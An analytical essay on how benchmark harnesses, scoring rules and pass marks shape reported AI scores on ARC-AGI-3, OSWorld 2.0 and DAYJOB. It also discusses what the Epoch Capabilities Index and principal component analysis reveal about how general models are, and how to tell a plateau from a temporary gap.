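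### The rise from 0.5% to 62.7%

The best model of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Leading models scored almost nothing on the benchmark in spring, but by autumn it was more than half solved. The 25 public games show the format, so developers may have trained their models on similar games. The paper argues that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier puzzle tests in the series. Such training should help less here, though, because the private games are designed to differ from the public ones.

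### What differed between the two harnesses

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model sees the game and replies with an action. The text of its reply carries over to later turns, but its hidden reasoning does not. If the model works out on turn 12 that red cells are dangerous and doesn't include this in its reply, it has to work it out again on turn 13.

OpenAI objected to this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol with its reasoning kept between turns and with compaction, which summarizes a long session instead of cutting off the start. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

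ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether the test had used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked some features. If it had, the official comparison with Opus 5 may have been slightly unfair to Sol.

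ARC Prize ran both versions itself for Astra. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had wanted. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the percentage scores on the 55 private games at each effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
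| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to Astra's score. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, which suggests that the score depends on more than how much the model thinks. A likely explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which it keeps. At low effort, it does some of that thinking privately and then loses it. At higher settings, better analysis on each turn makes up for the loss.

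Astra therefore seems to fail in the Standard harness mostly because it loses track of what it has worked out, and much less because it can't work it out. But a better harness doesn't fully explain Astra's 99.9%, because the same two settings only tripled Sol's low scores.

### Why ARC Prize compares models by the lower score

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, while the adapter relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games using only its visible notes.

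OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with two changed settings. The other two scores come from the official harness. Under the same settings, Astra led Opus 5 by 33 points, not 70. The Next Web repeated the uneven comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it.

OpenAI concluded from the 99.9% score that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and ARC Prize called the result a major milestone. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed goals, predictable rules and a narrow format, unlike most real-world problems. It now publishes scores from both harnesses.

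The higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn these games. Human players remember their thoughts between moves, so a test that erases a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage. The two settings also give Astra no information about the games. The lower score is the right one for ranking Astra against models that ran without such settings.

The 99.9% run matched people in actions but was much more expensive. It cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

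### Harnesses made for particular games

Good results with a harness count for less when its designers knew the games. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University tested a harness that let the model run Python code on its record of the game so far. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. They had developed the harness on three public games, and its benefits did not carry over reliably. Astra's adapter, by contrast, worked on almost all of 55 private games.

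The same doubt applies to *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which Strands Agents reports that score for Opus 5 with its open-source agent toolkit. The score is more than three times the model's official result, but it probably refers to the public games, since outside developers normally have only those to test on. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, and released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

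The form in which a model sees a game can greatly affect how well it plays. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five of ARC Prize's public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC Prize's private games, completed every level of all five. This suggests that reading the grid caused much of the difficulty. ARC Prize had argued the opposite in March, because Opus 4.6 could solve a game from the same grids when it had the right harness. But that harness included code for processing the grids, which may have helped the model read them.

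The text versions aren't an exact substitute, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relations that text can't reproduce. The public games are also easier than the private ones. A better test would convert the private games to text and run the same model on both versions.

Scores from the ARC Prize competition on Kaggle are another separate series. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 from November. Entrants have to run their systems offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours, so the score doesn't show whether any system has since overtaken Astra.

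### Long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

On computer tasks, the scoring rule can change the result as much as the harness does. *OSWorld 2.0*, which the research group XLANG Lab published in June 2026, tests whether a model can do office and creative work on a real desktop. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original.

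One of the new tasks is to file an expense claim. The model must read the company's instructions, find the receipts in an email account and the charges in a bank account, and take the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. It also has to notice that the evidence is inconsistent and ask the user about it.

A program then checks the final state of the computer, with a language model helping to decide about a ninth of the credit. Each task has 27 checks on average. The benchmark's partial score gives credit for each check the tested model passes, while its full-completion score counts only tasks on which the model passes every check.

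Opus 4.8 had the best result in June, when it completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Less than three months later, OpenAI's launch page for Astra reported 72.6%, which is also a partial score. Comparing it with the 20.6% would make the improvement look much larger than it is.

The sets of tasks also differ. OpenAI used the tasks that work without internet access, from an August version of the benchmark. According to *RSIAgent* (2026), this offline set contains 82 of the 108 tasks. On this set, OpenAI lists 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for Sol, both also with partial credit. These are the fairest comparisons for Astra's 72.6%, and Astra's lead over Opus 5 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

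### Partial credit and full completion

A model can get high partial credit even when it rarely finishes a task. Suppose a task has ten checks and a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each one. Its average score is 90% if the test gives partial credit, but about 35% (0.9^10) if the test counts only attempts that pass all ten checks.

The checks are not independent, so nobody can calculate one score from the other. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checks independently with a 54.8% probability, it would have completed about one task in 11 million. It actually completed one in five. The checks it passed were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and it earned an average of 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete.

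The table shows both scores, in percent, for several systems. The Qwen figures come from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), and those for Simular Sai and Claude Fable 5.1 are companies' own results collected in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*.

| System | Partial credit | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 | All tasks, June version |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 18.2 | All tasks, June version |
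| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | All tasks, June version |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3 | 21.2 | Developer's own test |
| Simular Sai | 73.0 | 28.3 | Developer's own test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | – | Offline set, August version |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are less than one point apart on partial credit, but Opus 4.7's completion rate is five percentage points higher. Simular Sai completed 28% of tasks with almost the same partial score as Astra, so Astra may well have completed under half. This is a rough guess because the test conditions were different.

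Partial credit is useful to researchers because it shows progress before any model can finish the hardest tasks. For someone who wants an expense claim submitted correctly, full completion is a much better measure. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* uses full completion in its chart for the benchmark.

The rate of full completion fell quickly as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. The models could usually click the right buttons and write working code. They failed more often at recovering information that the instructions didn't mention, keeping track of many items and noticing changes, much as models in the long-input tests lost count of balls and coins. They also spent less than 7% of their effort repairing their own mistakes.

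### A tax benchmark and its pass mark

Some tests of professional work pass an attempt only if nearly everything in it is right. DAYJOB: Tax has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, covering personal returns, partnerships, estates and international tax. In November 2026, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 10.8% of attempts passing, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6%. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

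An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria that tax experts wrote for that assignment, so these low scores don't mean that the models got 90% of the work wrong. If an assignment had 60 criteria, a return that met 56 of them would fail and score the same as an empty file.

The healthcare and finance versions of the benchmark clearly show how the pass mark affects the result. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions in detail. Originally, an attempt passed only if it met every criterion. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 passes at different marks, in percent.

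| Share of criteria required | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| 95% | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| 90% | 62.4 | 58.3 |

The middle row comes from Surge's current leaderboard. Surge doesn't give a pass mark for these two scores, but for the top models they exceed the original scores by exactly the average factors that Finley and colleagues report for a 95% pass mark. Anyone comparing the leaderboard with the original paper could easily mistake the effect of the new pass mark for progress, although the model is the same.

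No single pass mark solves the problem, because all the criteria count equally. In one finance task, a clerk has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The model has to decide whether the fund's reports can go to the client. It could find the error but wrongly allow the reports to go out once someone confirms the price's currency unit. It would then miss only one of 20 criteria and pass if the pass mark were 95%, even though the missed criterion covers the decision the client needs. If the pass mark were 100%, a model that made the right decision but left out a minor remark would fail. Giving the decisive criteria more weight, or making them compulsory, would be better than moving the pass mark.

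The order of the models on the tax test is also uncertain. Its scores appear to come from five attempts at each assignment, as in the other two versions. If so, the standard error of Sonnet 5.5's 10.8% is at least 2 points, and could be over 4 if a model tends to pass or fail the same assignment every time. Sonnet 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 could therefore be due to chance.

The scores also don't show how much of the difficulty comes from tax law itself. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* consists of research questions about corporate tax, so it is clear from the start what the model has to find out. In DAYJOB: Tax, the model instead gets a client's files and has to find problems that the client may have overlooked. A model can fail at that even when it has the relevant knowledge. In a similar healthcare task, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed a sign of a possible arterial injury, then decided not to question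 the diagnosis in the request.

Surge AI sells training data to AI developers and has published an account of how it improved an NVIDIA model, so tests on which every model does badly help advertise its services. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and the company has released 100 of its 130 healthcare and finance tasks for others to inspect. But Finley and colleagues don't report how often human professionals would pass, so we can't tell how even a score of 24% compares with human performance. Surge could settle much of this by having several accountants do the tax assignments under the same conditions and grading their work by the same criteria. If experienced accountants also failed most of the assignments, the low scores would be due more to the pass mark than to the models.

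## What the cases say about how general the models are

A model can score low because of its ability, its training or the way the test works, and only the first is good evidence of how general the model is. The table compares the cases on these points. "General progress" means that newer models, which are better at most other tasks, also scored higher on the task in question.

| Case | What it demands | Did training target it? | Did scores rise with general progress? | How much did the set-up matter? |
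|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall (MRCR) | Copying one of eight near-copies | Possibly; the problems are easy to imitate | Mostly, but Claude Opus 4.7 lost 46 points | Up to 13 points between testers |
| Using a whole input (LEAPS, OOLONG-Pairs) | Tracking changes, combining many facts | Unknown | Too few rounds of tests to tell | Greatly: 0.1% or 58% for GPT-5 |
| Full games of chess | Rules, state tracking, planning | Unknown for the leading models | Yes since 2025, but GPT-4o was worse than an older model | Greatly: 23 points for o4-mini |
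| Single chess positions | Reading a board, calculating | Unknown | Yes, from under 40% to 64% in seven months | Little, for most models |
| Chess-trained models | The same as full games | Yes | No, the gains came from chess training | Rating of 1472 or 1776 for Qwen3-8B |
| New games (ARC-AGI-3) | Discovering rules by trial and error | Perhaps, through similar public games | Yes, from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months | Greatly: 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |
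| Computer tasks (OSWorld 2.0) | Many dependent steps, noticing changes | Probably, since companies sell models for such work | Yes, though the versions of the test differ | Scoring rule: 54.8% or 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 |

The training column would be the most useful for judging transfer, but it has the most blanks, because outsiders rarely know what a new model was trained on.

The last column shows that some of the unevenness comes from how the models were tested. Astra could evidently learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, since it solved nearly all of them once the software let it keep its reasoning. The test set-up is much less likely to explain the drop in recall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

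### How Epoch's index turns many scores into one number

The most widely used attempt to measure general ability across tests is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains it by analogy with chess sites, which give ratings to puzzles as well as players. The index likewise gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve:

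expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the slope is 0.08, and the expected score rises from 39% to 59% as capability increases from 140 to 150. On the first ARC-AGI puzzles, the slope is 0.21, and the expected score rises from 25% to 72% over the same range.

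Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, scores on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI rise from 20% to 80% in about a year, while the same rise on one like WeirdML takes two and a half years. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on one test and slow improvement on another.

A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. Only differences between models are meaningful, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different effort settings, the index uses the highest.

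Nobody has run every model on every benchmark, so the index uses the scores that exist. It can compare two models that share no benchmark as long as other models' scores link them. But the comparison is valid only if a single ability determines performance on both sets of tests. A model that nobody has tested on chess still gets an implied chess score, based entirely on its results on other benchmarks.

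Most of the cases in the table are also missing from the index. The index includes Epoch's chess and secret-game puzzles and OSWorld 2.0, but not MRCR, LEAPS or ARC-AGI-3, so it couldn't reflect Opus 4.7's loss of recall. It can't include full games of chess either, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1 and can't use Elo ratings.

Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, and warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field. DeepMind's chess network would be an extreme example. A forum post, *General capability*, accepts the comparison with IQ but draws the more critical conclusion that the gap between 130 and 140 on such a scale needn't represent the same improvement as the gap between 140 and 150. The sizes of the steps depend on the formula the designers chose.

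### What principal component analysis finds

The index assumes a single underlying ability. To test this, Epoch AI also applied principal component analysis, which doesn't make that assumption. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If the dots lie close to a sloping line, you can estimate both scores closely from a model's position along that line. Principal component analysis extends this to any number of benchmarks. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

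The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scored high on it was better at more or less everything.

Half is less than it may sound. Suppose that all scores are on a common scale and that every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r. The first component's share of the variance is then

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With 30 benchmarks, a share of one half implies a correlation of about 0.48 between benchmarks. A model's score on one test would then account for only 23% (0.48²) of the variance in scores on another. A model could therefore still be strong at one task and weak at another.

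The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than Epoch would expect from random data. It gave positive weights to computer and office tasks, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness".

Unlike the index, this method needs a complete table. Epoch kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If a model were weak at chess but nobody had tested it on chess, this procedure would give it an ordinary chess score, because it resembles ordinary models in every other respect. Filling gaps this way probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are, though it's hard to know by how much.

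Some of the unexplained half of the variance is chance, since a score on a 100-question benchmark can easily be off by several points, and some comes from differences in harness and effort settings. The result therefore doesn't show that the models' abilities are half general and half specific. The rest of the unexplained variance may reflect real abilities that only one benchmark measures. With 39 benchmarks on a common scale, each contributes 1/39 of the total variance, or 2.6%, so a benchmark that tested a skill unrelated to all the others would produce a component too small to distinguish from noise. The analysis is good at finding patterns that several tests share, but it can barely detect a weakness that appears in only one.

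### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a company reports results on ten benchmarks. Its new model scores 90% on nine of them, up from 40% for the old one, while the tenth score stays at 20%. The mean rises from 38% to 83%, and a reader who sees only the mean can't tell that the tenth score hasn't changed.

More sophisticated methods can hide the gap more thoroughly than the plain average, which the failure still lowers by seven points. If every model scores 20% on the tenth benchmark, that benchmark adds no variance to a principal component analysis, and if the other nine rise in step, the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. The index would give the tenth benchmark a slope close to zero, because capability seems to make no difference to scores on it. Each model's index score would then depend almost entirely on the other nine.

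Comparing each of a model's scores with the one predicted from the index can reveal specific weaknesses. A model with a capability of 150 on the index should score about 72% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. If it scores 40%, the 32-point shortfall reflects either a specific weakness in the model or a fault in that test.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes something similar for whole subjects. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes but recalculates each model's capability from, say, the mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its other results suggest. These scores can't show whether models are improving faster in one subject than another, because Epoch rescales every subject so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, as they do overall. If all companies had made twice as much progress in mathematics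 as in software, the rescaling would remove the difference.

### Deep or contingent

Scores on different benchmarks rise together, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of them.

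AI has looked both narrow and general at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict text beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

Correlations between benchmark scores can't settle whether the deep account is right. Across benchmarks that shared enough models, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. The small difference fits the deep account, but Epoch also points out that models released years apart will rank in nearly the same order on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Comparing only models released within a few months of one another would be a fairer test because it would remove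 most of the effect of time.

Better evidence comes from cases in which skills changed independently. Opus 4.7 got worse at exact recall but better at programming, Muse Spark's recall rose sharply within about a month, and chess training left Qwen3-8B's mathematics and programming scores almost unchanged. A single underlying ability would not produce this pattern, so all three cases favor the contingent account.

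Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that Claude models have scored higher on software than on the overall index in most generations. Noise should change direction from one model to the next, so the consistent lead suggests that Anthropic has been investing in software, which would match its public emphasis. The shortfall in mathematics has nearly closed, with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both within one point of their overall score. Either targeted work on mathematics or general progress could explain this.

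There is also good evidence that what models learn in one area helps them in others. Companies train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Yet when Kolasani and colleagues had models play chess against an opponent that made random moves, reasoning models did far better than others. Some companies may have trained their models on chess too, but probably not all of them did. Learning to work through problems step by step probably helped with chess as well. The reverse seems to have happened with Qwen3-8B, which got better at logic puzzles after being trained on chess.

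The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September 2026, which is probably too large a jump for general progress alone to explain. At 14 index points a year, the best models should have gained about seven points in that time. For that gain to produce the jump, the benchmark's slope would have to be 0.83, four times as steep as for the first ARC-AGI puzzles. Part of that steepness comes from the scoring rule, which squares a model's efficiency and so pushes weak results toward zero. Developers may also have worked on games of this kind, or models may have improved at exploring unfamiliar environments, which would be a fairly general skill.

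The boldest claim for transfer came in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions substantial progress on robotics tests. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the model got much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Anthropic also says it beat most specialized robot-control systems on one public test with a simulated two-armed robot. If independent testers confirm this, it will be strong evidence for the deep account, since the specialized systems had far more direct practice. But even without explicit training on the tasks, the model may have trained on simulations, engineering problems or robot software that resemble them.

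Neither account fully fits the cases, because some kinds of training, especially training to reason, seem to help with almost every task, while recall over long inputs and strong chess need separate work.

### Where chess fits in

If chess drew on the same ability as other reasoning, models that are good at programming should also be good at chess. Kolasani and colleagues compared models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.686, which they call moderately strong. Their p-value of 0.0888 implies that the comparison covered only seven models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a very strong positive one.

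The seven are also closely related. Only eight versions of four models played the engine, and six of those were o3-mini or o4-mini at different effort settings. Much of the correlation may therefore exist only because more reasoning helps with both tasks, so it is weak evidence of whether models from different companies would show the same pattern.

The correlation compares the models' order, so even a perfect one wouldn't mean that they were equally good at both tests. They could all do well on one and badly on the other and still rank identically. Kolasani and colleagues note that o1 had outperformed 89% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces, whereas o3 at low effort was only a little above chess.com's average rating of 611. People who enter programming contests are presumably a more select group than people who play online chess, so the real difference was probably larger than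 these figures suggest.

Grouping benchmarks by which models do well on them is another way to see which tasks chess resembles. A rough clustering of 27 benchmarks in Epoch's public data treats two tests as close if each model scores about as far above or below average on one as on the other. With three different grouping methods, Epoch's chess puzzles were grouped near software repair, command-line work and office tasks, but not near competition mathematics. One possible reason is that both chess and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools) require a model to think through the consequences of an action.

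The grouping is fragile, because many pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common. It also fits poorly with Claude's chess results. Claude models have long been relatively strong at agentic work, so the grouping implies that they should be relatively strong at chess, but in Game Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 was rated more than 1,000 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Full games and puzzles are different tests, and a harness can suit one company's models badly, but a shared ability for multi-step reasoning should have helped in both games and puzzles.

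A more careful analysis, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single number with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The four-number version predicts scores left out of the calculation much better than the one-number version.

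Some of that improvement may come from the human scores, so it doesn't prove that describing models alone takes four numbers. Only 6% of the table had data. Without extra assumptions, such as that each release in a model family usually improves on the last, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The result is still a useful warning about the word "general", because a scale that orders models well may compare them poorly with people.

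### Why weaknesses attract attention

Researchers and journalists tend to choose tests that are hard for models, because a benchmark on which the best model scores 5% makes news and one on which it scores 95% is of little use for comparing models. Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether it tracks general ability, but notes that the unusual benchmarks people hear about may be the ones that models fail.

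Looking only at a model's lowest scores can suggest weaknesses it doesn't have. Suppose a model is equally able in 100 subjects and answers 70% of questions correctly in each. If each test has 50 questions, chance alone will put its lowest score at around 54%. Someone who saw only that test would think they had found a weakness. If the test were repeated with new questions, the score would usually move back toward 70%.

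The failures on long inputs and in early chess tests are too large and frequent to be due to chance, but the way testers choose benchmarks distorts how common such failures seem. Once models solve a benchmark, testers replace it with a harder one, as they did with the single-needle test. The list of known weaknesses therefore stays about the same length even as its contents change. *General capability* adds that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure, because designers choose tasks that current models can't quite do. Designers are as uninterested in a test that no model will pass for ten years as in one that every model already passes.

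Companies, by contrast, select results that favor their models. Google launched Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led, and other developers do much the same. To estimate how uneven a model is, someone would have to choose the tasks before seeing any results, perhaps by sampling from what people do at work, and then report every score.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, comes closer to this by using tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six models she tested, including the two with the highest index numbers, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's work is a narrow sample, heavy on research and data, but nobody designed it to make models fail.

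### Missing world models, wider training and ability profiles

Some critics think the unevenness shows that language models lack something entirely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that they lack world models, meaning stable internal records of things and their states that a system can consult and update. He often cites chess, where a model can recite the rules and has read many games, yet still makes illegal moves. He thinks a system that had truly learned what a chessboard is would not make even one illegal move in a hundred.

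Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects a language model's errors to compound over a long answer because the model produces text one token at a time. He also thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. A child learns how objects behave mostly by watching and handling them, so LeCun wants systems that learn to predict, at an abstract level, what will happen next in a scene and use those predictions to plan.

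The best evidence for these views is how models fail when a situation is unfamiliar or has many changing parts. In LEAPS, models that could find almost any fact in 512,000 tokens often did no better than simple strategies at following balls under cups. GPT-5 played chess far worse when researchers placed the pieces at random. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI systems seemed to struggle to learn from their own experience in EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game.

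The stronger claim, that language models can't have world models at all, fits the evidence less well. Transformers trained on game records have learned to track the pieces, and the best general models now choose legal moves more than 99% of the time without being given a list of them. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, but reasoning models often do. His point about the physical world has held up better so far, which is one reason an independent check of Fable 5.2's robotics results would be informative.

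Others expect broad enough training to suffice, whether or not a deep general ability exists. The writer Steve Newman, quoted by Epoch AI, calls it a trillion-dollar question how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution", meaning covering them in training. The case for optimism is practical, since a customer who needs a contract checked doesn't care whether the skill transferred from mathematics or came from a million practice contracts. Developers also have money, methods that work for many kinds of task, and a record of closing gaps once they try. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle, but adds that in a contingent world, where no deep general ability exists, every improvement has to be paid for, so progress would depend on continued investment.

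The difficulty with this plan is that nobody will think to include every rare task. Suppose that training covers 98% of the tasks in a job and a worker does 20 a day. The chance of meeting at least one uncovered task in a day is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, so a model doing the job would meet one about every third day. How well it handled that task would depend on transfer from its training, which the plan was supposed to make unnecessary. Hong's result is what one would expect if current models still have this problem, although her tasks could also have been hard for other reasons.

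Some researchers score a model's abilities separately, since neither side's case reduces to one number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its abilities. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory and long-term memory, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories.

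A total score can hide a zero like that one. A system could reach 90% while forgetting everything it learned at the end of each session, and the paper warns against reading the total without the profile. It also argues that developers use long context windows and outside search to compensate for missing memory, which makes models look more complete than they are.

The approach also has weaknesses. Psychologists derived the ten abilities from correlations between people's test scores, and the four-axis analysis suggests that models' strengths don't group in the same way. The total also depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally, and would change if memory counted for more than speed. Broad categories can also hide narrow failures. Chess isn't scored separately, so a model could do well at mathematics and reasoning, earn a high total, and still play an illegal move.

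## How to tell a plateau from a temporary gap

General language models still play chess far worse than the best chess programs, and they lose track of balls under cups in long inputs. Either weakness could be a plateau, where the score stays below the attainable maximum despite newer models, more reasoning effort and better harnesses. It could also be a temporary gap, which closes with ordinary progress in training, data or harnesses. A few scores are rarely enough to tell which.

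### Why three scores don't reveal a ceiling

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time. They rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off near a ceiling. If L is the ceiling and t counts generations of models, a common formula for such a curve is

score = L / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

where b sets how fast the score rises and a sets where it starts.

Suppose three model generations, released at equal intervals, score 10%, 20% and 35%. The table shows two curves fitted to these scores, one with a 60% ceiling and one with a 100% ceiling.

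| Generation | Actual score | Curve with a ceiling of 60% | Curve with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 35 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| 4 | – | 47.1 | 54.4 |
| 5 | – | 54.3 | 72.4 |
| 6 | – | 57.7 | 85.3 |

Both curves come within about half a point of every actual score, but one predicts a lasting plateau and the other predicts that models will eventually solve the benchmark. Their predictions for the fourth generation are 7 points apart. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a fourth score of 51% would fit either curve. The test would need about 750 questions to keep the 95% ranges around the two predictions from overlapping. By the fifth generation, the predictions are 18 points apart, and even a 100-question test would usually show which curve is wrong.

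This calculation treats the first three scores as exact, but they also contain sampling error. The curve that passes exactly through 10%, 20% and 35% has a ceiling of 80%. If chance had lowered the third score by 5 points, to 30%, the ceiling would be 40%. If it had raised the score to 40%, each score would be double the one before, and the curve would have no ceiling.

### Six checks

Waiting for more generations of models is slow, but other evidence can sooner help distinguish a plateau from a temporary gap. The table lists six checks and the results that would support each conclusion.

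| Check | Points to a plateau | Points to a temporary gap |
|---|---|---|
| Several generations of models, on one version of the test and one harness | Scores stay level | Scores keep rising |
| The true maximum, once faulty questions are gone | Scores remain well below it | Scores were already near it |
| More reasoning effort or more attempts | Little gain | Large gain |
| A better harness | Little gain | Large gain |
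| Training aimed at the task | Scores level off below the maximum | Scores rise toward the maximum |
| Fresh variants of the task after that training | Scores fall back | Scores stay high |

The first check needs a fixed test because a change to the test can look like progress in the models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports such a change to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that includes Tier 4. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit for each problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. A model tested after that date may have scored higher than its predecessor partly because it could use more tokens. Epoch re-ran some recent models under the new limit, so those models are comparable, but older scores still reflect the old limit.

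A single model release without improvement is also weak evidence of a plateau. On the longest MRCR inputs, scores were flat from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose by more than 20 points with GPT-6 Astra.

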